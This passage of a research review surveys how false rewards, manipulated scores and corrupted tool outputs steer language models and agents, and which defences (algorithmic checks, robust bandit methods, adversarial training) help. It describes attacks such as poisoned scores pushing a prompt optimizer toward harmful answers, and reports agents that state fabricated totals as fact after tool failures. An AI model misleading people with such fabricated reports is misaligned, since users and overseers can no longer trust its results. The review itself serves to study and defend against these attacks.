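Details with no bearing on the answer strongly affected the verdict. The share of honest scorekeepers cleared by both Qwen models fell by 24 to 35 percentage points when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5. The answer letters mattered more for Llama, whose accuracy fell by 22 to 32 points when "honest" had the later letter of the alphabet. When nothing had changed, Qwen 72B cleared 81% of honest scorekeepers in a version written as sports commentary and 38% in one written as meeting minutes. Neither the round nor the letter changed the rate of correct verdicts on liars by more than about three points. Adding a line that said swaps and lies were about equally common hardly helped any of the models.

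The models couldn't write out any reasoning. The task only requires comparing two numbers, so a model that could write down the comparison might recognize many more honest scorekeepers as honest. In the slot-machine experiments by Hayes and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo made far fewer mistakes when it had to estimate each machine's payoff before choosing.

Identifying a liar also had little effect on the models' choices. Each history ended with reports on two new buttons, and in a separate prompt the model had to pick the one that paid. If the scorekeeper lies, the right button is the one it reported as losing. In games where the models had correctly identified a liar, the Qwen models picked the right button only 12–20% of the time, and Llama did so 37–44% of the time. The prompt for this choice didn't include the model's verdict on the scorekeeper, so asking for both in one prompt might work better.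 But as tested, a scorekeeper that these models would call a liar could still steer most of their choices.

### Following a false score

False scores can also influence longer tasks. A prompt optimizer is a language model that rewrites another model's instructions, guided by feedback on the answers those instructions produced. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, told GPT-4.1 to make the answers more helpful but gave it scores that contradicted this goal. The new instructions followed the scores. On a standard safety test, the share of harmful answers rose from 7% at the start to 54% at the worst point in 50 rounds of revision.

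With the ordinary helpfulness score, the share never rose above its starting level, even though every request in the training set was harmful. The optimizer was therefore much more sensitive to manipulated scores than to harmful requests. However, the share rose to 27% with an unmanipulated score that measured only correctness, so part of the danger comes from scores that leave out something important.

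Unlike a player in the button game, the optimizer could read the answers as well as their scores. It could have detected that the highest scores went to answers that didn't fit its instructions, but it kept following the scores. Under a weaker form of manipulation, marking the text that might not be genuine reduced the rise in harmful answers from 23 percentage points to 7. GPT-4.1 could apparently discount false feedback when the prompt showed where it might be.

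Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They gave optimizers based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrong answer keys for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. The final prompts did not perform significantly worse than those written with correct keys. On the logic puzzles, however, prompts written without any keys did perform significantly worse.

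A model can ignore false feedback without noticing that it is false. Melcer and colleagues think that the optimizers mostly learned the format of the task and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and took little from any one question. Optimizers can still learn those things from a wrong answer key. Similarly, *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) reports that Llama 2 70B improved prompts about equally well on three of four tasks whether it saw real mistakes or invented ones.

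The kind of falsehood probably matters too. The wrong keys gave a different wrong answer for each question, so they didn't add up to a general instruction, whereas the scores in Zhao and colleagues' experiment all pushed in one direction. The null result is also uncertain, because most comparisons with 30 trials per setup had only a 79% chance of detecting even a large loss, and those with five trials had only a 12% chance.

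False rewards in the context can also mislead networks trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes a way to train these networks to withstand such rewards.

### When misleading evidence is worse than none

Agents that carry out tasks often get evidence instead of rewards, such as search results or the output of a calculator. A false reward misstates how good a choice was, while false evidence misstates a fact. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested how much harm false evidence does. (They are a different group from the ones that studied the planet game and human exploration.)

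Their agents had up to eight steps to search for pages, look things up and give an answer. Searches returned the right material in the clean condition and paragraphs from other pages in the corrupted condition. In the no-feedback condition, they returned no evidence, so the agent had to rely on what it already knew. The prompt and available actions were the same in all three conditions.

The first four rows of the table are for questions that require facts from several pages. Their scores show how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers in fact checking and school mathematics.

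| Task and model | Clean | No feedback | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Fact checking, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 52 | 14 |

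Every agent did worse with misleading evidence than with none. GPT-4o scored 52.7 from memory but only 2.8 when its searches kept returning the wrong paragraphs.

These figures probably exaggerate how often the agents accepted false facts, because an agent can also fail by searching too long. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps in the corrupted condition, so it may often have run out of steps while still looking for better material. The fact-checking scores are below what random guessing would give, which also suggests that many runs ended without a usable answer.

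The calculator results are clearer evidence of misplaced trust. The calculator returned numbers that were off by about 10%, and always the same wrong number for the same calculation, so repeating a calculation couldn't expose the error. Qwen2.5-7B solved 14% of the problems with this calculator, compared with 52% without feedback. Plausible false text also hurt its performance. When the searches returned pages on a related topic that didn't contain the answer, it scored 9.5 on the questions, less than half its score without evidence.

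Later evidence could repair much of the damage. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 when only the first search was misleading, compared with 44.8 when all searches were clean. GPT-4o also coped well with one bad result, but not with repeated ones. In a separate test, however, Zhang and colleagues found that corrupting only Qwen's first result caused a large share of the total damage. This is hard to reconcile with the score of 39.1, unless the false text in that test was much more disruptive.

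Expressions of doubt did not show that the agent had noticed the problem. Qwen2.5-7B failed more often in runs where it hedged more at the first step. Warning agents that the evidence might be unreliable raised their scores by only one to six points. Checking whether repeated searches agreed helped Qwen but hurt Llama. An agent that rejects bad evidence still has to answer from memory, and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 2.9 when it did so.

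### Errors with and without a warning

Agents notice a fault much more often if it comes with an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran agents on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and inserted one fault into each run. Some faults produced an explicit error, while others made the tool return a wrong value that looked normal, such as a number that was 20–60% off or a list with one item missing. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a version that reasoned at length before acting and one that did not. The two Claude versions were the same model with its thinking mode on or off, while the DeepSeek and Qwen3 versions were separately trained models.

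The agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of runs with an explicit error and 59% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of cases where the tool had worked. If the same rate of false alarms applied to the wrong values, the agents really noticed only about 44% of them. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result made no measurable difference, and no other model received that instruction.

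The reasoning versions noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than the others. They changed their next action 10 points more often, but were no better at completing the task. These averages cover only three pairs of models, and the result for noticing was clearest in Qwen. The measure may also understate how often reasoning models notice faults. A separate model judged whether the agent had noticed a fault from what it wrote next, so an agent that noticed one without mentioning it was counted as missing it.

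Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that agents were less likely to state a wrong answer as fact when they reasoned in writing. Their four agents worked with files, databases and web services, and 6–26% of the runs with a fault ended in such an answer. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. Removing written reasoning raised the share of such answers from 17% to 26% overall, and from 38% to 52% when the tool returned partial data.

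The two studies may be compatible. Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from their agents, while Kraishan told every agent to work step by step and gave the reasoning versions extra room to think. Some written reasoning probably helps, but more of it doesn't necessarily make an agent more suspicious of its tools. Even with reasoning, most agents in Kaynar and colleagues' study accepted bad data when they first received it. When a tool returned partial or damaged data, they repeated the request at most once in 91% of runs.

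An agent warned about a bad value may still use it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that after a warning about a suspect result, agents gave a wrong answer 70% of the time. A short prompt that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18%. Some agents therefore seem to have used the suspect value because they treated a numerical answer as required.

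### Why early errors last

A false result may do more harm at the start of a task than later. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, studied agents based on GPT-5.1 that judged things like loan applications and financial products. The agents began with a bias toward the wrong conclusion, and their tools could return evidence against it. The agents could revise their plans after each round of feedback.

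The first round corrected 46% of the biased plans, the second 13% of those that remained, and the third 7% of the rest. After three rounds, about 44 of every 100 biased plans were still biased.

The corrections might have become rarer only because the easy cases were gone. To test this, Zang and colleagues forced the bias to stay in the plan through one chosen round, then let the agent continue as usual. This raised the share of wrong final decisions by 30 percentage points when done in the first round, 9 points in the second and 4 in the third.

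Both explanations seem partly right. Forcing the bias through the first round kept about 46 biased plans in 100 that the agent would otherwise have corrected. The final share rose by only 30 points, so later feedback must have corrected about 16 of those plans, or 35%. The first round would have corrected far more of them, so timing matters. But the second and third rounds corrected only 19% of the biased plans that survived the first round without being forced, so those plans were also harder to correct.

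The agent's own record helped sustain the bias. The share of wrong final decisions fell from 44% to 31% when each round's prompt included only the task and the previous round. It also fell when the tools returned more evidence against the bias.

### When the feedback is true and the world has changed

The studies so far test whether a model can recognize a false report. The button game also has the opposite case, where the reports are true but the buttons have swapped. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests how agents react to such a change. The agents scheduled meetings using three groups of tools that could all do the same job, but only one group worked at a time. Each call truthfully reported success or failure. The working group changed without warning after turn 15, and after turn 40 the test continued in one of three ways. The table shows the percentage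 of the next 25 turns in which the agent completed its task.

| Model | No further change | First group works again | Third group works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

All four agents did worst when they needed a group that had never worked before. DeepSeek often kept calling the same group after it stopped working, much as DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed with the old planet in the reversal game. GPT-5.5 did better because it called several groups in the same turn. Even when nothing changed, only about half of its calls went to the group that worked.

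Ye then gave the agents a win-stay, lose-shift rule, telling them to reuse the tool that had last worked and to switch groups after a failure. Accuracy is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so two shares of one half give 0.25. With this instruction, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo and Gemini hardly improved.

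The rule works well here because a failure always means that the group has stopped working. If rewards were noisy, an agent following the rule would leave a good option after one unlucky result. A false report of failure would have the same effect, so an agent that adapts quickly to change is also easy to mislead. An agent that ignores failures would seem to resist false reports of failure.

### How far the bandit results carry over

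Only two studies, Nik Khah's and Zhao and colleagues', tested general-purpose language models with false rewards or scores. Ye's successes and failures work like rewards, but they are all true. The other experiments used answer keys, search results and tool outputs, which are evidence rather than rewards. Nik Khah's game is the closest to the planet game, but the models read finished histories and were asked directly about honesty. A model that is choosing planets might never consider honesty without being asked.

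False evidence is also easier to check than a false reward. An agent can compare a wrong total with the table it came from, or a false claim with what it learned in training, but a model in a bandit task usually has nothing to check a reward against. Suppose planet X really has coins on 75% of trips, and someone reports eight trips in a row as empty. Honest reports would look like this only once in about 65,000 sets of eight trips, so an explorer who knew the 75% figure would be right to suspect a lie. Without that figure, the explorer would just conclude that the planet is poor. If agents miss many false facts that they could have checked, a model playing a bandit task is unlikely to notice false rewards by itself.

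The size of the effects carries over less well, because one false fact can determine an answer, while one false reward usually moves an estimate only a little. We therefore can't infer from the collapse of GPT-4o's score how far false coins would shift its choices between planets.

Early results have a lasting influence in both settings, but for different reasons. In the planet game, models stop visiting the other planet, so they never see evidence against their choice. The planning agents received evidence against their early bias but often kept the bias anyway. Showing a model more results might therefore be enough to correct it in the planet game, but not in the planning agents.

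A planned reward schedule could steer even a model that judged honesty perfectly. A verified record of any trip in the planet game would match the reported reward, so the model should correctly conclude that the reports are honest. To reveal the steering, the record would also have to include the reward the other planet would have given on the same trips. Everitt and colleagues recommend this kind of information, about situations the learner is not in, as a defense against false rewards.

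## What makes a model harder to steer, and at what cost?

An adversary that times true rewards can keep a model on Planet X because the model rarely checks Planet Y. An adversary that reports false rewards succeeds because the model treats them as true. These weaknesses are separate, because a model that explores more may find that Planet Y also has coins but will still learn from false rewards as readily as from true ones.

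The easiest remedy is to add a warning to the prompt, which helped some models disregard misleading names but hardly helped others. The table lists four more extensive remedies.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A classical algorithm makes or checks the choices | The program around the model | Tests with a false history and a reversed goal in the prompt |
| Training on examples of good exploration | The model's weights | Tests with honest rewards |
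| Training against an attacker | The weights of a small, purpose-built network | Tests with false rewards from trained attackers |
| An algorithm that allows for false rewards | The rule for choosing | A proof that limits the loss for a given amount of falsehood |

### Letting an algorithm check the model's suggestions

In *Beyond Numeric Rewards*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined a language model with an algorithm for dueling bandits, tasks in which the chooser picks two options each round and learns only which one won. A better option wins more often, but not every time. Strong regret measures how far both chosen options fall short of the best one, while weak regret counts only the better of the two.

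On its own, GPT-4 Turbo quickly found the best option and kept including it in duels, so its weak regret was lower than that of the standard algorithms. But it never settled on pairing that option with itself, which is the only way to bring strong regret to zero. It assumed that such pairings weren't allowed, even when the prompt explicitly permitted them. It was also easy to mislead. When the record began by falsely showing that each of the other options had beaten the best one ten times, the model got stuck comparing poor options.

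The combined system, LEAD, treats the model's choices as suggestions to test:

1. The model suggests two of the remaining options. A program runs duels between them until one is clearly ahead or the match reaches its maximum length.
2. The winner plays a match against each of the other remaining options.
3. If it wins them all, the program repeats the matches with a stricter standard of proof. An option that passes this check stays in use for the rest of the game.
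4. If it loses a match, the program runs one round of a standard algorithm, Interleaved Filter 2. This algorithm compares its own current favorite with all remaining options and drops those that clearly lose. An option that clearly beats the favorite takes its place.
5. The program asks the model for new suggestions and continues until one option is left.

LEAD's expected strong regret grows no faster than K log T / ε however bad the suggestions are, apart from slower-growing factors, where K is the number of options, T is the number of rounds, and ε is how far the best option's chance of beating the second best exceeds 50%. Raising T from a thousand to a million only doubles log T. The proof applies when the duels have fixed odds and the options have a consistent ranking.

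Some loss from checking the model's suggestions is unavoidable. Xia and colleagues prove that an algorithm with no such loss would have to adopt the model's suggestion immediately and keep it. The algorithm could then lose in every round if the model always suggested poor options.

They also prove that an attacker who can edit the prompt can harm a language model that works alone. The proof assumes that the model does no worse than picking pairs at random, but a model can do worse. Suppose there are five options and the best one beats each of the others equally often. Picking pairs at random then gives 80% of the maximum strong regret even without an attacker, while getting stuck on two poor options gives 100%. GPT-4 Turbo did get stuck in this way. LEAD's guarantee doesn't need this assumption.

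Xia and colleagues tested LEAD with the false history and with a prompt that told the model to minimize its reward. LEAD settled on the best option within 2,000 rounds in both cases, while GPT-4 Turbo's regret kept growing. Interleaved Filter 2, which uses no language model, also succeeded. LEAD used the strict standard of proof that its guarantee requires in these tests, but in ordinary tests it had lower regret with a much looser standard.

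In these tests, only the prompt contained false information. The program relied on its own count of the duel results, which were genuine. Someone who could falsify those results would mislead the algorithm too, and LEAD never returns to an option it has dropped.

### Letting the model only predict

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, used the language model, usually GPT-3.5 Turbo, to predict each option's reward from the record. They left the choice to a classical algorithm, which used those predictions.

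One version imitates Thompson sampling. It picks the option with the highest prediction and uses the sampling temperature to make the predictions vary, a lot at first and less later. The other version sets the temperature to zero and adds randomness when it chooses. An option that doesn't have the highest prediction gets the probability

P = 1 / (μ + γ × gap)

where the gap is how far its predicted reward is below the highest one. The top option gets the remaining probability. On the 75/25 planets with correct predictions, the gap is 0.5. With μ = 2 and γ = 5, Y would get 22% of the trips.

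Both versions had lower regret than GPT-3.5 Turbo choosing directly with the prompt that worked best for it in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments. The tasks had 16 options, each described by four numbers. The first version did better on average, and the second varied less between runs. Temperature had helped little when models chose directly. It may work better here because it varies the predictions, so options with similar predictions often swap ranks, while a clearly worse option rarely ranks first.

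The advantage depended on what the options' names revealed. When the options were concept names and the model had to match one to a passage of text, choosing directly worked about as well. When the options were arbitrary numbers standing for product tags, the first version did much better, and its lead grew when the number of options rose from 10 to 30. The first version also needs a separate prediction for every option in every round, so 30 options can require 30 requests per round instead of one.

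The rewards in these experiments were accurate apart from random noise. A false reward would enter the record like any other and change the next prediction, and neither algorithm can correct it.

### Does the task need a language model?

A designer could also leave the language model out. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a test for when to do this. The test is based on experiments that compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with numerical algorithms such as LinUCB, a version of UCB that estimates rewards with a linear formula. The numerical algorithms can handle text as embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

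In a simulated film-recommendation task, the best method depended on what determined the reward. When a simple linear formula determined it, LinUCB's regret was 37, compared with 190 for a language model that chose directly and 256 for random choices. When features of the text determined it, LinUCB's regret was 10 and the model's was 12, but regret was 3 when the model predicted all the rewards together and an algorithm chose. These figures are averages of five runs.

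The test has two steps. The first is to decide whether judging the reward requires understanding the text in a way that similarity between embeddings can't capture. If it does, a language model is probably worth using. If the answer is unclear, the second step is to run LinUCB with embeddings of different lengths, which costs far less than running a language model. If short or medium embeddings bring LinUCB close to the language model's accuracy, the language model isn't worth its cost. The first step is only a rule of thumb. Berdica and colleagues used small models from 2024, so stronger models might justify their cost more often.

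In the two-planet game, the reward depends only on the planet and the trial, so a language model isn't needed to choose between the planets. Using one has no benefit here, and the model tends to settle on one planet early. But replacing it with LinUCB or UCB does not protect against false rewards, since a small amount of false feedback is enough to mislead UCB.

### Training a model to explore

When a task does need a language model, training could improve its exploration. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of teaching Gemma and Gemini 1.5 models to behave like UCB.

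The simplest method was algorithmic guidance, which needs no training. A program calculates each option's average reward and an exploration bonus, α√(log t / N), and puts both in the prompt. Here t is the round, N is how often the model has chosen the option, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose the record contains 20 finds in 60 trips to X and one empty trip to Y. With α = 1, X has an average of 0.33 and a bonus of 0.26, and Y has an average of 0 and a bonus of 2.03. The model only has to add the two numbers for each option and pick the one with the larger total, which is Y.

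Nie and colleagues also put five sample games played by UCB into the prompt, and separately fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on UCB's games. The table shows each method's win rate, which is the percentage of comparisons with other choosers in which it earned significantly more. The simple tasks had 5 or 20 options. The film tasks also described a user, whose tastes affected the reward. For sample games and fine-tuning, the table gives the better result from two formats.

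| Method | Flash, simple | Pro, simple | Flash, films | Pro, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of past rounds | 28 | 46 | 0 | 7 |
| Averages and counts | 35 | 60 | – | – |
| Algorithmic guidance | 32 | 60 | 46 | 64 |
| Sample games in the prompt | 50 | 56 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning on UCB's games | 66 | – | 89 | – |
| UCB or LinUCB itself | 91 | 91 | 96 | 96 |

Fine-tuning helped most, and it made Flash better than the larger Pro model. Some of the skill carried over to harder tasks. After training on easy games with five options, Flash won 48% of hard games with 20 options, up from 34% without training. The format of the training games also mattered. On the simple tasks, training on games that listed every round led to a 66% win rate, compared with only 28% for training on games that summarized the results.

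Guidance helped much more on the film tasks than on the simple ones, and the two small Gemma models did worse with it. Even with guidance, Flash chose the best option in only 17% of the first 1,000 rounds on one group of tasks, compared with 65% for UCB. This resembles the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found in Gemma 2. A program that has already calculated both numbers could add them itself and get UCB's win rate.

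Later training work has had mixed results. In 2025, Schmied and colleagues made Gemma 2 less greedy by fine-tuning it, but some of the greediness remained. In a 2026 experiment, training Qwen3-4B on task completion made it explore less.

None of these training experiments included an adversary. Because UCB's trips to Y are predictable, even a perfect imitation of it would offer little protection in the planet game. With the settings from the earlier examples, UCB would make about 92 of 100 trips to X if an adversary kept Y empty whenever UCB went there. That split is almost as one-sided as the choices of the three models that the trained adversary steered most.

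Random trips to Y are harder to counter, and Sun and colleagues' second rule guarantees some. With μ = 2 and γ = 5, it gives Y at least a 14% chance, even if the model predicts a certain reward on X and none on Y, so on average it would find at least three or four of Y's 25 rewards. These trips also increase regret in honest games. On the 75/25 planets, the rule would have a regret of 11 even if the model's predictions were perfect, about twice that of the careful explorer from the earlier section.

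### Training against an attacker

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, by Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, trains a network directly on false rewards. The network is a small, four-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained only on the task. It reads a record of choices and rewards and predicts the best option. The experiments don't test any general chat model.

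In the main task, the learner chose among five options for 500 rounds. Each option's average reward was between 0 and 1. In each round, the attacker had a 40% chance of replacing the true reward with a false one, and the learner couldn't tell when this happened. The simpler attacker added a fixed positive or negative amount to each option's rewards and was penalized if the changes were too large overall. For example, subtracting 1.5 from the rewards of an option that averages 0.9 would lower its observed average by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, to 0.3.

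The researchers trained the learner and its attackers together on 200 tasks, with a separate attacker for each. In each round, the learner played against the current attackers, which then adjusted their false rewards to lower its true earnings. The learner then practiced naming the best option from the corrupted records, using correct answers the researchers supplied. After training, they tested the learner against attackers that had trained against a different copy of it.

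They also trained an adaptive attacker, a second transformer that read the history of the game before setting each false reward. The table shows regret over 500 rounds. Both kinds of trained attacker had practiced against a learner with attack training. The random attacker added amounts it drew at random before the game.

| Learner | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker | Random attacker | No attacker |
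|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained against fixed attackers | 23 | 88 | 40 | 14 |
| Transformer, trained against adaptive attackers | 38 | 37 | 41 | 21 |
| Transformer without attack training | 62 | 98 | 37 | 12 |
| Thompson sampling | 106 | 90 | 34 | 9 |
| UCB | 101 | 94 | 38 | 16 |
| UCB that ignores extreme rewards | 88 | 85 | 32 | 16 |

The learner did well against the kind of attacker it had trained against. But the learner trained against fixed attackers did about as badly as Thompson sampling against an adaptive one. Training against adaptive attackers solved this, but it raised regret in honest games to 21, more than twice that of Thompson sampling. The estimate of 21 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 30.

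The random attacker did less harm than the fixed attacker to every learner without attack training, but more harm to the one that had trained against fixed attackers. A trained attacker benefits from lowering the best option's rewards, so the learner may have come to treat oddly low rewards as a sign of a good option, which doesn't work when the attacks are random.

The learner also benefits from knowing what rewards look like when no one has tampered with them. In this task, a reward of −1 is very unlikely to be real. In the planet game, a trip whose coin was hidden looks like any other empty trip. A grid task in which the attacker could change a reward by at most one point is closer to the planet game, and attack training helped less there. It raised the learner's earnings under attack from 216 to 242, but lowered them from 307 to 267 when there was no attacker.

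Finally, the method depends on good training answers. When the researchers replaced 30% of the best options in these answers with the second-best ones, regret on the main task rose from 24 to 41 under attack and from 13 to 26 without an attacker. Correct answers and realistic attackers would be much harder to supply for a chat model that handles many kinds of tasks.

### Limiting the damage from false rewards

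A mathematical guarantee can cover attackers that nobody has trained against. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, measure the total amount of falsehood as

C = Σ max |reported reward − true reward|

C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the adversary makes to any option's reward in each round. In the planet game, C counts the trips on which the adversary changed the result for at least one planet, even if the explorer never saw the change. The adversary knows the learner's probabilities but must set the rewards before the learner makes its random choice.

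Their method starts from active arm elimination, which tries the options in turn and drops one for good when its average reward is clearly below another's. The margin for error around each average is roughly √(log T / n) after n tries. An adversary that falsifies a few early rewards can make the algorithm drop the best option, and the algorithm can't correct the mistake because it never tries a dropped option again.

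If the learner knows a limit on C, it can add C/n to each margin. It will then keep the best option with high probability, but it will need much more evidence to drop a bad one. Suppose an explorer on the 75/25 planets allows for ten false reports. The extra margins for the two planets add up to 20/n, which stays above the true gap of 0.5 until the explorer has made 40 trips to each. Those 40 trips to Y add 20 to its regret, even if every report was true.

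Lykouris and colleagues reduce this penalty by running several copies of the algorithm. In each round, one copy, picked at random, makes the choice and learns from the result. The fastest copy gets at least half the rounds, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. If the adversary falsifies eight rounds, the copy that plays an eighth of all rounds gets about one false round on average, so it's much less likely to drop the best option. When a slower copy drops an option, all the faster ones drop it too. This way the method doesn't need the value of C beforehand.

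With high probability, its regret is at most of the order of

Σ [(K × C × log(KT/δ) + log T) / Δ] × log(KT/δ)

The sum runs over the worse options, Δ is how far each one's average is below the best, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a fixed number of rounds, the limit grows in proportion to C. No algorithm that does very well on honest rewards can avoid this growth. Such an algorithm rarely checks options that look bad, so if an adversary makes the best option look bad, the algorithm can go a long time without checking it again.

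*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improves on this guarantee, and *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists later extensions, including one to dueling bandits. A robust dueling algorithm could work better with a language model than Interleaved Filter 2 if the duel results might be false.

These guarantees are for long games and give no useful limit for a game of 100 trips. Even in the simpler version with wider margins, the proof allows about 1,200 tries of Planet Y before the learner drops it, with no false rewards and a 10% chance of failure. Limiting regret also doesn't limit steering, because an explorer who always goes to the adversary's target in the 25-reward game has no regret against the better planet.

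### Resisting false rewards and adapting to real change

Lykouris and colleagues assume that the options' true average rewards never change. If they do change, caution about false rewards becomes a disadvantage.

Suppose that on the 75/25 planets, a quick explorer leaves X after three empty trips in a row and a patient one leaves after eight. An adversary can make either of them leave by hiding coins. On average, it has to hide about two finds to mislead the quick explorer and six to mislead the patient one, or about three times as many. The patient explorer also almost never leaves X through bad luck, while the quick one does so about once in 84 trips.

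If the reports are honest and the planets swap, X has coins on only 25% of trips, so the quick explorer leaves after about 5 more trips on average. The patient explorer needs about 36, because each find resets its count. Each trip to the wrong planet adds 0.5 to regret, so the swap adds about 3 for the quick explorer and about 18 for the patient one.

More patience can't solve this problem, because hidden coins and a real swap can look the same, as in the button game. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a verified record of a trip.

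A test with only false rewards can also make an insensitive model look well protected. DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely reacted to losses in the reversal game, so hiding a few coins would probably not change its choices, but it was very slow to leave the old planet after a real swap. A test needs both false losses and real swaps to show whether a remedy improves a model's judgment or only makes it slower to react.
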